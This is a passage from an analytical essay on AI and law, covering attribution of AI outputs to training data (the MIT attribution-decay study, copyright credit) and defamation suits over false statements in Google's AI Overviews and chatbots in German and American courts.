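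### Getty's false notices

Getty's American lawsuit against Stability AI included a claim under section 1202(a), which prohibits people from knowingly attaching false copyright information to a work. The provision seems to fit Getty's case, because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermark although Getty had not made them.

The claim failed in April 2026 because the complaint did not support the required intent, although nobody disputes whose watermark it is. According to AI Law Wiki's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Judge Thompson found nothing in the complaint to suggest "a specific intent to induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal the infringement", but she let Getty amend the claim. If a model draws watermarks because it learned from many photographs that have them, that is poor evidence that anyone meant to hide something. Composites add a further problem under both subsections.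 If an output infringes nobody's copyright, a missing or false notice on it conceals no infringement by that output, so the claimant would have to point to some other infringement, such as the copying for training.

### Dastar and the source of the Nile

Trademark law once seemed to offer another way to get credit, because it prohibits companies from misleading the public about the origin of goods. The Supreme Court mostly ruled this out in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War, based on Dwight Eisenhower's book *Crusade in Europe*. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them and sold the result as its own set of videos, without mentioning Fox's series.

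Fox complained that Dastar was passing off Fox's work as its own. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical product, not the author of the ideas or expression in it, and Dastar had produced the videos. If "origin" included the author, trademark law could give authors control over works after their copyright had expired.

Justice Antonin Scalia also thought that courts could not tell whom to credit. Fox had commissioned the series from Time, Inc., and much of the footage came from the American armed forces, British and Canadian government agencies, and unidentified newsreel cameramen. If Fox deserved credit, the cameramen arguably did too. He wrote that trademark law did not require a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". A company could also be sued for omitting an author's credit or for including one that seemed to imply the author's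 approval.

Scalia was worried about a documentary with perhaps a few dozen contributors, but an image generator has billions. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Tigar dismissed the programmers' own claim of false designation of origin in 2023. *Dastar* still leaves room for claims about false use of someone's name, so the artists in *Andersen* can argue that Midjourney misled people about whether they endorsed it, although they cannot demand credit for their influence.

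### Geddes's proposal for a new right

Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers* (2026), wants Congress to create a right to credit designed for AI. She mentions the illustrator Tomer Hanuka, who in 2023 found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name. She argues that artists used to manage without such a right because their communities expected people to give credit and because few people had the skill to imitate a distinctive style. AI has almost completely removed the second protection.

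Geddes's proposal is partly a response to *Kadrey*, where Judge Vince Chhabria warned that AI books could compete with the originals if they were "similar enough" in subject or genre. He accepted that Meta's model reproduced no more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book. Geddes thinks this reasoning, taken further, would threaten human writers too, since anyone who writes in a popular genre competes with earlier books. She would keep the ordinary test of similarity and require companies to disclose the copyrighted training data in an output's metadata, so that people who like a style could find the artists who created it.

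Under her proposal, artists would gain no new power to forbid imitation and no new right to payment, and she expects credit only to mitigate the loss of work. An illustrator whose clients have switched to a generator because it is cheap would gain little from having her name in a file.

The duty would arise from training, not resemblance, so it could in principle cover composites as well as near-copies. It would also give section 1202 something to protect, since anyone who stripped the required credits might be removing an actual notice. The benefit depends on which training data the company must list. A full list for Stable Diffusion would have billions of entries and be the same for every picture. Such a list would have helped Andersen and the 50,000 owners in London learn whether Stability had used their work, which is a good reason to require disclosure, but the buyer of one picture would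 learn almost nothing from it.

A short list would be more useful but much harder to write. The company could credit an artist whom the user named in the prompt, or one whose picture the output nearly copied. Even then it would have to avoid implying that the artist approved, the problem that Scalia described. The oil portrait of an old sailor has no artist in its prompt and no close match in the training set, so the company would need some way to tell which of the thousands of painters had influenced it.

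## Measuring causation: the MIT experiment on removing artists from the training data

To find out which painters to credit for the portrait of the old sailor, a company could remove one painter from the training data, generate the portrait again and see whether it changed. Researchers call this the leave-one-out test. Dai and Gifford, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied it to image generators and published the results in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They found that once the training set was large enough, there was often no single image, person or artist whose removal would have changed a given picture.

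### Why nobody retrains for every artist

A model's weights contain no record of the pictures that changed them, so the reliable way to learn what the model would have produced without an artist is to train a new model from scratch on everyone else's pictures. Testing every artist this way takes one training run per artist.

The largest art collection in the experiments had 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. Dai and Gifford (2024) reported in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an early version of the study, that training one model on this collection took a few days. At three days each, training 2,108 models, one with each artist removed, would take a single graphics card more than 17 years.

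Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and a researcher can mistake that difference for an artist's influence. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of just 50 training examples in a small language model. To average out the randomness, the researchers trained one full model and 50 reduced ones from each of 50 starting points, a total of 2,550 runs. Most earlier researchers avoided these extra runs by estimating influence from a finished model, but they disagree about what some of those estimates mean.

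### Switching off whatever saw the artist

Dai and Gifford built their generator out of parts that they could remove. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and clearing it away step by step, predicting each time which part is noise. For most of their experiments, they trained 22 diffusion models, each on a different half of the training set, and averaged the predictions at every step. They call this a diffusion ensemble, and the models in it are its components. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain artist's work, they switched off every component trained on it and generated the picture again from the same noise.

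This works only if switching off one artist's components doesn't remove other artists as well. Dai and Gifford gave each source a code, a row of 1s and 0s with one digit per component, where a 1 means that the component trains on that source. With four components and two 1s in every code, they could tell six sources apart:

| Source | Code | Trains components | Components left after removing it |
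|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so the other five sources remain. The codes must all have the same number of 1s. Otherwise, a seventh source with the code 1000, for example, would train only component 1 and disappear along with A.

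Twenty components, with ten 1s in each code, can distinguish 184,756 sources, more than the 162,770 images in the largest training set. Each further component nearly doubles that number, so 33 components would be enough for more than a billion sources, although a company would then have to run up to 33 models for every picture it sold.

Removing A also switches off half of the ensemble, and B, C, D and E each lose one of their two components. A picture might therefore change even if A had contributed nothing, which makes a changed picture weaker evidence than an unchanged one. If the picture stays the same, a generator that never saw A's work can still draw it.

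In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls the method "absolute" because it deletes every influence of the removed data, which is nearly right. In the 2024 version, the artwork models used a converter from Stable Diffusion to compress and expand pictures. Dai and Gifford acknowledged that the converter's vast training data might overlap with their own, and switching off components doesn't affect the converter. For faces, they also trained their own converter on separate pictures. The converter doesn't decide what to draw, so any overlap probably matters little.

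### How the effect of one artist shrank

Removing each source from the training set in turn gives one alternative picture per source. Dai and Gifford call the distance from the original picture to the most different alternative the original's counterfactual radius. If removing painter A changes a portrait by 3 units, B by 5 and C by 4, the radius is 5. A small radius means that no source made much difference on its own.

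The MIT experiment measured the distance between pictures in two ways. Geometric distance compares them pixel by pixel, which can mislead because shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels. Semantic distance compares what the pictures show, using OpenCLIP, a program that represents a picture's content as a list of numbers.

The MIT researchers trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The collections included handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs of objects, celebrity faces and artworks. In 16 ensembles they removed one image at a time, in six every picture of one person, and in two every work by one artist. They used this radius to measure attribution decay, and it generally shrank as the training set grew.

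The decline roughly followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training images divided the average radius by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the training set accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in geometric radius and 59% in semantic radius. The kind of picture evidently mattered too. The 2024 version of the paper extrapolates the trend to 100 million images and predicts changes too small to see.

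The radius also fell when the researchers considered only people or only artists. The evidence is thinnest for artists, because it comes from only two ensembles, one with 1,336 artworks and the other with 50,000. The smaller collection consists of faces and the larger one covers art in general, so size may not be the only reason for the drop between them.

### Ruling out other explanations

The effect might have come from the ensemble, with its removable parts. To check, Dai and Gifford used the slower method of training a separate model for each removal, on small sets of handwritten digits. They trained one model on 256 digits and 256 more with a different digit left out of each, then did the same with 1,024 digits, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

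Another possible explanation was proportion, since one image is a much larger share of 256 than of 162,770. To test this, they divided the digits at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which took out about 1% of the images whether the set had 256 or 8,192. The radius still fell as the set grew. But each random group was a mixture of ordinary digits, so removing one never removed a whole kind of picture. The test doesn't cover the harder case of an artist who supplies 1% of a collection in a style nobody else uses.

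Decay also persisted when every ensemble saw each image the same number of times, and when the researchers measured similarity with two other programs. Ensembles that responded to text prompts, trained on between 712 and 162,770 celebrity pictures, gave the same result. This makes the finding more relevant to commercial generators, but nobody in these experiments asked for a picture in the style of a named artist. Users of Runway's generator could do so, according to the artists in *Andersen*. If every picture with Andersen's name in its caption were removed from a training set, the model might no longer connect the name to her work. A leave-one-out test on such a request could well help her.

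In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for pictures that did not change at all. Exact matches are very rare with ordinary images, so they trained an ensemble on digits with only black or white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of exactly zero. According to the 2024 version, the researchers had sorted about 60,000 digits at random into 190 groups, and each of the 20 components had seen only about a tenth of the data. Removing a group therefore switched off two components instead of the usual half, which makes an identical result easier to get. The 14 digits show that an output can stay the same whichever single group is removed, but the claim that outputs are "often" unattributable relies on the many pictures that change slightly.

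Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two models on non-overlapping sets of about 100,000 celebrity faces. When the models started from the same noise, they generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble anything in either training set. With 100 pictures or fewer, each model reproduced its training pictures instead. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same agreement between models with only 2,048 faces each, provided that training stops before the models begin to memorize. These experiments go further than removing one person from the training data, since the two models shared no training pictures and still generated nearly the same faces, apparently because both had learned what faces have in common.

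### The nearest match and the actual cause

People usually look for the source of a generated picture by finding the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford did this too, then checked whether the matching image had affected the output. For one picture from the model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When they removed all of Campin's work from the training data, the model produced a significantly different picture.

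For a picture from the model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. This time, removing all of Jones's work from the training data hardly changed the picture. Anyone who credited Jones because of the resemblance would have credited a painter whose work had little effect on it.

The false attribution rate estimates how often that happens. Suppose the researchers match 100 pictures to their nearest artists, then regenerate each picture with a model trained without the matched artist's work. In 72 cases, the new picture is still closest to the same artist. Some matches also change by chance, so the researchers repeat the test but remove randomly chosen artists instead, and the match survives in 90 cases. Dividing 72 by 90 gives a false attribution rate of 80%. In the real experiments, the rate rose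 with the size of the training set.

Paul Melcher, who has worked in photo licensing for more than twenty years, is too pessimistic when he concludes in Kaptur that creators should stop building cases on resemblance because the nearest match is usually wrong. Every picture has a nearest match, even if no judge would consider the two similar, and the Jones comparison may have been such a match. A high error rate for nearest matches is therefore weak evidence about near-copies, the outputs that copyright claimants can use. GEMA's evidence that ChatGPT had copied its lyrics was a long stretch of matching words.

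The 2024 paper gives Melcher some support. For a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, it reports that some training images were very close to the generated ones, and that removing them made no visible difference. But most people write a 7 in much the same way, so a close match between two 7s is weak evidence of copying.

### What the experiments leave open

Dai and Gifford's largest training set was about 6,000 times smaller than the billion or so images behind some commercial generators. The trend gives good reason to expect even less influence per artist at that scale. However, famous pictures appear repeatedly in images from the web, unlike in a tidy research collection. Dai and Gifford note that commercial models still produce near-identical copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that made ten million pictures a day would produce about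 ten copies a day.

The MIT researchers also removed only one unit at a time, and they say their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups. Removing all Dutch portraitists could change every portrait, even if removing one changes nothing. They suggest that attribution might work at some level coarser than the individual artist, but they did not look for such a level.

It is still unknown whether the same decay occurs in language models, which are at the center of the best-known copyright cases. The MIT researchers expect it because they suspect that the cause is redundancy. Features that matter to the model occur in many training images, so others can replace any one of them. Text also has plenty of redundancy. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports experiments that varied the redundancy of a language model's training text, and attribution methods did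 worse when there was more of it. The experiments tested whether the methods could find documents that support a known fact, so the result fits the explanation but doesn't confirm that the decay occurs in language models.

Developers often delete duplicate images so that a model memorizes less, but Dai and Gifford point out that if redundancy is the cause, deleting duplicates might also make individual sources matter more.

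Some journalists went well beyond these findings. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says no direct causal link can be drawn between an artwork and an output, even when the two look exactly alike. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) says a developer could remove all of Picasso's work and the output might still resemble a Picasso. That could happen, but only because a large collection also contains reproductions, posters and imitations. As Melcher observes, a model with no information about a painting cannot draw that particular painting, and the ensemble removes a file but not every copy of the work.

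### Two fires and one house

Dai told MIT that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, then "that piece of data didn't affect the output". If the same is true of every piece, he said, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This reasoning fails when there are more causes than the result requires, which philosophers call overdetermination.

The standard example is a house that burns down when two fires merge, either of which would have destroyed it alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so by Dai's reasoning neither fire affected it. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, which amounts to a leave-one-out test. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause the harm alone.

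Dai and Gifford cite a 1973 paper by David Lewis for their definition of attribution. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis wrote that the simplest version of this kind of analysis obviously fails when causes are redundant. Redundancy is also Dai and Gifford's explanation for attribution decay. If they are right, the leave-one-out test is least reliable as a test of contribution in the models where it detects no contribution from anyone.

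Suppose twenty painters in a training set painted old sailors with weathered skin, lit from one side, and a model needs the work of at least fifteen of them to learn the look. Removing any one painter leaves nineteen, so its portrait of a sailor stays the same and the test gives each of the twenty a score of zero, even though removing all twenty would spoil the portrait. A zero therefore means that the model could do without the painter's work. It doesn't distinguish her from a photographer of dogs whose pictures had nothing to do with the portrait.

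*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with eight data points and a small model that sorts them. Most of the points have close neighbors, so removing any one of them changes nothing and each gets a score of zero. Only the point with no neighbor gets any credit. The Shapley value, which averages what a point adds over every order in which the points could join the training set, gives this point the highest value and gives smaller values to points in larger clusters.

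Adding up individual effects can also overstate a group's effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Researchers have to remove or add the whole group to measure its contribution.

Memorized text shows the problem more clearly. The chorus of "Atemlos" probably appears on many web pages. If OpenAI had left out any one of them, ChatGPT would very likely still have produced the chorus, so every page would get a zero, even though the chorus obviously came from the song. The test gives the right answer only if the researcher removes every copy of the song, which is difficult when nobody knows where all the copies are.

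An election is a closer comparison than the two fires, since either fire could burn the house alone but no single painter could teach a model to paint portraits. If a candidate needs 51 votes out of 100 and gets 70, no single voter decided the result, but each of the 70 helped to elect her. Some legal scholars would say a vote contributed if some group of the votes she received was large enough to win with it but not without it. Under this test, all twenty painters of sailors contributed to the portrait.

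Many other people would also qualify, including everyone whose pictures helped the model learn hats, beards or the sea. The test is useful for showing that the contributors played a part, but it is far too broad for deciding whom to sue or pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts also treat people who added minor causes inconsistently, though they always hold someone liable for a cause that was enough to do the harm alone.

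Proving that the painters contributed to the output would not give them a copyright claim, because how side light falls on an old face is a matter of technique, which copyright does not protect. The argument from overdetermination is more useful to people who want payment for training data, because they can use it to answer a company that says each artist's work was worth nothing.

### Access and the clean room

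Dai and Gifford suggest that a picture with no identifiable source "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". Access is half of the usual indirect proof of copying. They reason that if a model could have generated the picture without being trained on a particular work, the picture did not depend on access to that work.

The MIT researchers cite an article about clean rooms, which software companies use to defend against accusations of copying. A company asks engineers who have never seen a rival's program to write one that does the same job. If their program resembles the rival's, the company can argue that the job itself required the similarities. An ensemble with one artist switched off resembles a clean room because it produces its output without using that artist's work.

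The clean-room comparison doesn't disprove access. The clean-room engineers had not seen the rival's program, whereas the model that produced the disputed picture had trained on the artist's work. George Harrison would probably not have escaped liability by showing that he could have composed "My Sweet Lord" without hearing "He's So Fine". The question is what happened, and Stability has not denied copying images for training.

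A clean-room model might still help a company in a narrower way. If a model that never saw a photographer's work produces the same pose and lighting, those features are probably common ones that copyright does not protect. A court should accept such evidence only if the company has removed every copy of the work. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* after a developer had removed all of Hockney's paintings. Dai said it could if traces of the painting remained in the data. Such traces might include parodies or photographs showing the painting, and a model that learned from these would still have learned from Hockney.

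Few companies could run the test today. Ordinary commercial generators are not ensembles, so a company would have to retrain its model or build a new one from removable parts. Gifford describes doing so as an obligation for the industry. Companies could then regenerate a picture until its radius was small enough and sell only that version. Such a filter might catch some near-copies, which would benefit artists. It would miss a copied work that appeared in the data under several names, since removing one name would leave the copies under the others.

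James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who co-wrote the photocopier comparison, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity was due to copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for interesting models, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying. Judges are used to this, having decided most copyright cases without measuring influence. The lack of a reliable test matters more in close cases, where a picture somewhat resembles an artist's work and such a test could have settled the question for either side.

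### Privacy and the advantage of scale

The MIT researchers see a benefit for people whose photographs are in training sets. Faces generated by their larger models were often independent of any one person in the data, and they argue that this preserves those people's privacy. This is a fair point about a generated stranger, who is unlikely to be a disguised version of someone real. It is weaker as a general guarantee, because the researchers measured samples of ordinary outputs. Someone with a rare combination of features has fewer lookalikes in the data who could replace her, and anyone whose photograph the model has memorized gets no protection. The benefit also comes only from collecting more people's photographs, which many of those people would regard as the original intrusion.

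Artists have a similar complaint about copyright. Melcher sums it up as "Scale becomes a legal shield", and he objects to treating a model as compliant because nobody can trace its outputs. The paper itself acknowledges that a company could get around protections against market substitutes if it collected enough material. Dai told Yavuz that if you regard training on people's data as infringement, it is ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

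The shield covers less than this suggests. As Yavuz points out, it doesn't protect a company against training claims like Andersen's, and a company that relied on it would have to defend copying an enormous number of works. For outputs, attribution decay would matter most in the unusual case where an artist has found a resemblance.

The objection is stronger as a point about bargaining. An illustrator who asks a company to license her pictures or delete them has little leverage if the generator works equally well without her. The same is true of every other illustrator who negotiates alone. Dai told Yavuz that the argument fails if every artist sues together, because the model would not exist without their work.

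## Defamation: false AI summaries in Munich and Minnesota

A person whom an AI system falsely accuses of fraud has to identify only the speaker, not a copied work as an artist suing over a generated picture must. The dispute is usually over whether the company that runs the system counts as the speaker. Courts in Germany and the United States have begun to answer that question in cases about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

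### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

The Munich case concerned a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam, produced an AI overview accusing the shop of luring people into subscriptions they didn't know they had bought, demanding money customers had already paid, ignoring their letters and repeatedly changing its name to cover its tracks. The overview advised readers to be extremely careful. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" when users typed the shop's name.

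A second search on January 26 produced a different text, with a new accusation that customers were billed for "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls they couldn't remember. Both texts linked the publishing house to two firms it had no connection to. One of the firms had a similar name, which may be how the mix-up began. The accusation about telephone calls evidently came from the first page Google listed, which was the law firm's warning about someone else.

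The overviews had some basis in fact. Google showed the court real customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. Its system had apparently combined these complaints with fraud by an unrelated party. The result was far more damaging than the reviews, because people may still order a magazine that sometimes arrives late, but few will buy from a company they believe is a scam.

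The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so the lawyers filled in its online form. On February 10 the search still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with one of the dubious firms.

### Why the court held Google responsible

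Under German civil law, people can obtain an order against anyone who unlawfully interferes with their rights. A direct interferer causes the harm, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that somebody else causes. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers, which must act only when alerted to a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews and argued that it merely displayed other people's information.

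LG München I, which had ruled for GEMA six months earlier, decided on May 28, 2026 that Google was a direct interferer. One reason was that the overviews had their own wording and structure. They opened with "Ja" in answer to the user's question and arranged the accusations under headings that no linked page contained. The judges gave more weight to the claims that appeared in no linked page, such as the connection with the two firms and the frequent name changes. They held Google responsible for the results because it had chosen to offer the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

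Google also lost two legal protections. The European Union's Digital Services Act shields companies that store material for their users, but no user had supplied these accusations. The leniency that search engines get did not apply either, because Google could have checked its overview against the linked pages without contacting their authors, and because people can use the internet without a summary above the search results.

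At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can open the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges compared users of the overviews to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. In German law, a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. The overviews also made sense on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

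Their last argument concerned the victims, who could not sue the owners of the linked pages. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, victims would often have no claim against Google either, since showing that an accusation of fraud is false can take a thorough examination. Nobody would then be answerable for the statement. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calls this the judgment's most consequential passage. It is also the most relevant to composites, since the publishers had no source to sue because Google's system had combined several of them.

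The argument is strongest for invented claims. If a linked page had called the shop a scam, the publishers could have sued its author, and there would have been no protection gap. But the judges also prohibited claims that may have come from customer reviews, such as that nobody could reach the shop by telephone. They reasoned that Google had put the complaints in its own words and so adopted them. Google then had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. Since every summary rewords its sources, this reasoning could make Google answerable for nearly everything in an overview. The reasoning goes well beyond the protection gap, and it seems to me the easiest part of the judgment to attack on appeal.

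The judges treated the statement that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when they are harsh or badly argued, but this one rested mainly on the false connection with the two firms. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

The publishers lost on two points. They could not stop Google from linking them to a debt collection company, because working with one is not disreputable and they had offered no evidence that they did not work with one. They also could not prohibit a sentence about selling subscriptions by dubious means, which they had inferred from the overviews but which appeared in neither. The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly on limited evidence, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.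 Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

### Agreement and disagreement among German courts

Several other courts had already moved in this direction. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling of September 2025 that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle under competition law. PPC Land reports that the surgeon who brought that case lost because the overview was not false. In the same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a false statement by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

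On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about Google's AI Mode, a search feature that answers questions in longer texts. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a search for a doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work produced a text that wrongly attributed to him a different former professor's criminal conviction and employment lawsuits. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. The judges remarked that Google could have put his objections to its own AI and learned that the text was wrong. That remark may be too optimistic, since a chatbot might also agree with a convicted fraudster who denied everything. But the doctor had pointed to a specific confusion between two people, which a careful employee could have checked.

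Vetrugno sees a convergence among the German rulings, but a Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to overviews that named cheap imitations of its fragrances and linked to the sellers. The judges held that an ordinary user regards an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write its own content. They also thought Google did not control the answers' content, which depended on what others had published.

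The two rulings are partly compatible. The perfume company relied on trademark law, so it had to show that Google was using the company's brand names in Google's own commercial communication. The sellers had in fact compared their products with the famous perfumes, so the overviews did not attribute a false claim to anybody. However, the Berlin judges also said that users would see a summary of other people's content even if the text did not explicitly mention its sources. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's front-page reader, who takes the answer at face value. In the appeal from Hamm, the Federal Court of Justice could settle which court is right about ordinary users.

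### Wolf River Electric

In the United States, the closest parallel involves Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer. People who searched for the company saw an AI Overview with the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. In 2024, the attorney general, Keith Ellison, sued companies that lend money for solar panels, but Wolf River was not a defendant, and the pages Google cited didn't report any suit against it.

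Wolf River sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had canceled contracts because of the overview and claiming at least $110 million in damages. To recover that much, it will need evidence of much wider harm than a few cancellations, which will be hard to find because most people who decide against a solar installer never explain why. During 2025 the two sides argued largely about which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court, and Wolf River asked to have it sent back.

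The publishers in Munich only wanted Google to stop, so they didn't have to prove fault. Wolf River wants compensation under American law, where a claimant must get past a federal immunity for other people's content and show that the defendant was at fault.

### Section 230 and content from somebody else

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a customer posts a lie about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the site. The immunity does not cover content the service itself creates, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

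Google's best precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his name and found a preview that showed the words "indecency with a child" shortly before it. The words came from a different case on the same legal website, and Google's software had placed the two fragments next to each other. An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed somebody else's text. The false impression came from putting true fragments together, so even simple compositing can leave an injured person without a remedy.

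The Wolf River overview differs because Google's system wrote a new sentence. If the system had displayed one line from an article about Ellison's lawsuit, followed by one from Wolf River's website, Google could have argued from *O'Kroley* that readers drew the wrong conclusion from other people's words. But the overview stated that Ellison was suing Wolf River, which nobody else had said. That false statement is also what harmed the company, which makes this a good case for the *Roommates* test.

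Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have taken the same view. None of this binds a court, and Google can reply that a summary is only a more readable version of a search preview. That argument is convincing when the summary accurately repeats a false page, because somebody else provided the information and the injured person can sue the page's author.

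### Fault when no person wrote the sentence

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia who campaigns for gun rights, lost the best-known American AI defamation case. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organization. ChatGPT wrote that Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, was accused of embezzling the organization's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it.

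A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he supplied and OpenAI told users that the system made mistakes. She also found that Walters had suffered no loss and had not shown even carelessness, though as a public figure he had to prove that OpenAI knew the output was false or was reckless about whether it was. She did not rely on Section 230.

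Most of this reasoning fits AI Overviews poorly. One skeptical journalist read the statement about Walters, while Wolf River alleges that its customers believed Google's statements and acted on them. The Georgia judge was reluctant to call a company careless merely because its chatbot could make errors, since every chatbot can. Wolf River can propose a more specific precaution, because a search engine has the cited pages at hand when it writes the answer. The search engine could check whether any of those pages reports a lawsuit against the named company before telling the public that there is one. An operator could reasonably limit such checks to serious accusations against identifiable people and businesses.

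The standard of fault that applies to Wolf River is less clear. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's highest court required companies suing the media to meet the public-figure standard in some cases on matters of public interest. Google might benefit from that rule if it counted as media. It would then be claiming a publisher's protections under state law while denying under Section 230 that it published the statement.

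For public figures, the best evidence of fault may be a complaint that the company ignored. Nobody at Google knew about a particular overview before it appeared, but somebody may know after the victim complains. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is relying on this argument in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not support this. Google's system seems to have confused him with Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI.

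Keene says he complained several times in the following weeks and that Google privately apologized for an error by its AI. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Google had argued that its overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and that a disclaimer warned about mistakes. Durkin treated the presence of any disclaimer as a disputed question. Keene still has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true, because the court regards him as a limited public figure, someone prominent on a particular subject.

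Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes and had sometimes cited sources that did not exist. Google responded that most of the claims concerned errors in its old Bard chatbot that it had dealt with in 2023, and that a creative user can get any chatbot to produce something misleading. In July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end the case early, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Like the ruling for Keene, this decision lets the claim continue, but Starbuck still has to prove it.

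### Why blending can help the claimant

The artists in *Andersen* lost because they could not point to a particular picture inside the composite output. The publishers in Munich likewise could not blame any of the websites, since none had made the accusation, but the lack of a source helped them against Google. The less an overview draws on any particular page, the harder it is for the operator to attribute the statement to somebody else. The same is true under Section 230, which protects Google only to the extent that another person provided the information.

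A claimant can therefore compare each accusation with the linked pages. If a page already contains the accusation, whoever wrote it is a possible defendant; if not, the operator is. The hard cases are those in which an overview exaggerates its sources, for example by presenting three customers' complaints as a general practice. "Three reviewers say they paid and received nothing" may be accurate, while "the shop takes money and delivers nothing" is a new and much worse claim. Courts will have to decide how much exaggeration makes a statement the operator's own. The Munich judges required very little, and the Berlin judges required a great deal.

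Having a defendant does not guarantee a remedy. In December 2025, a First Nation community in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently because Google's system had confused him with another man with the same last name. The harm was easy to see, since the organizers had acted on the overview. MacIsaac sued Google but later discontinued the suit, so the case will not produce a judgment on who was responsible.

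### The case against making operators pay

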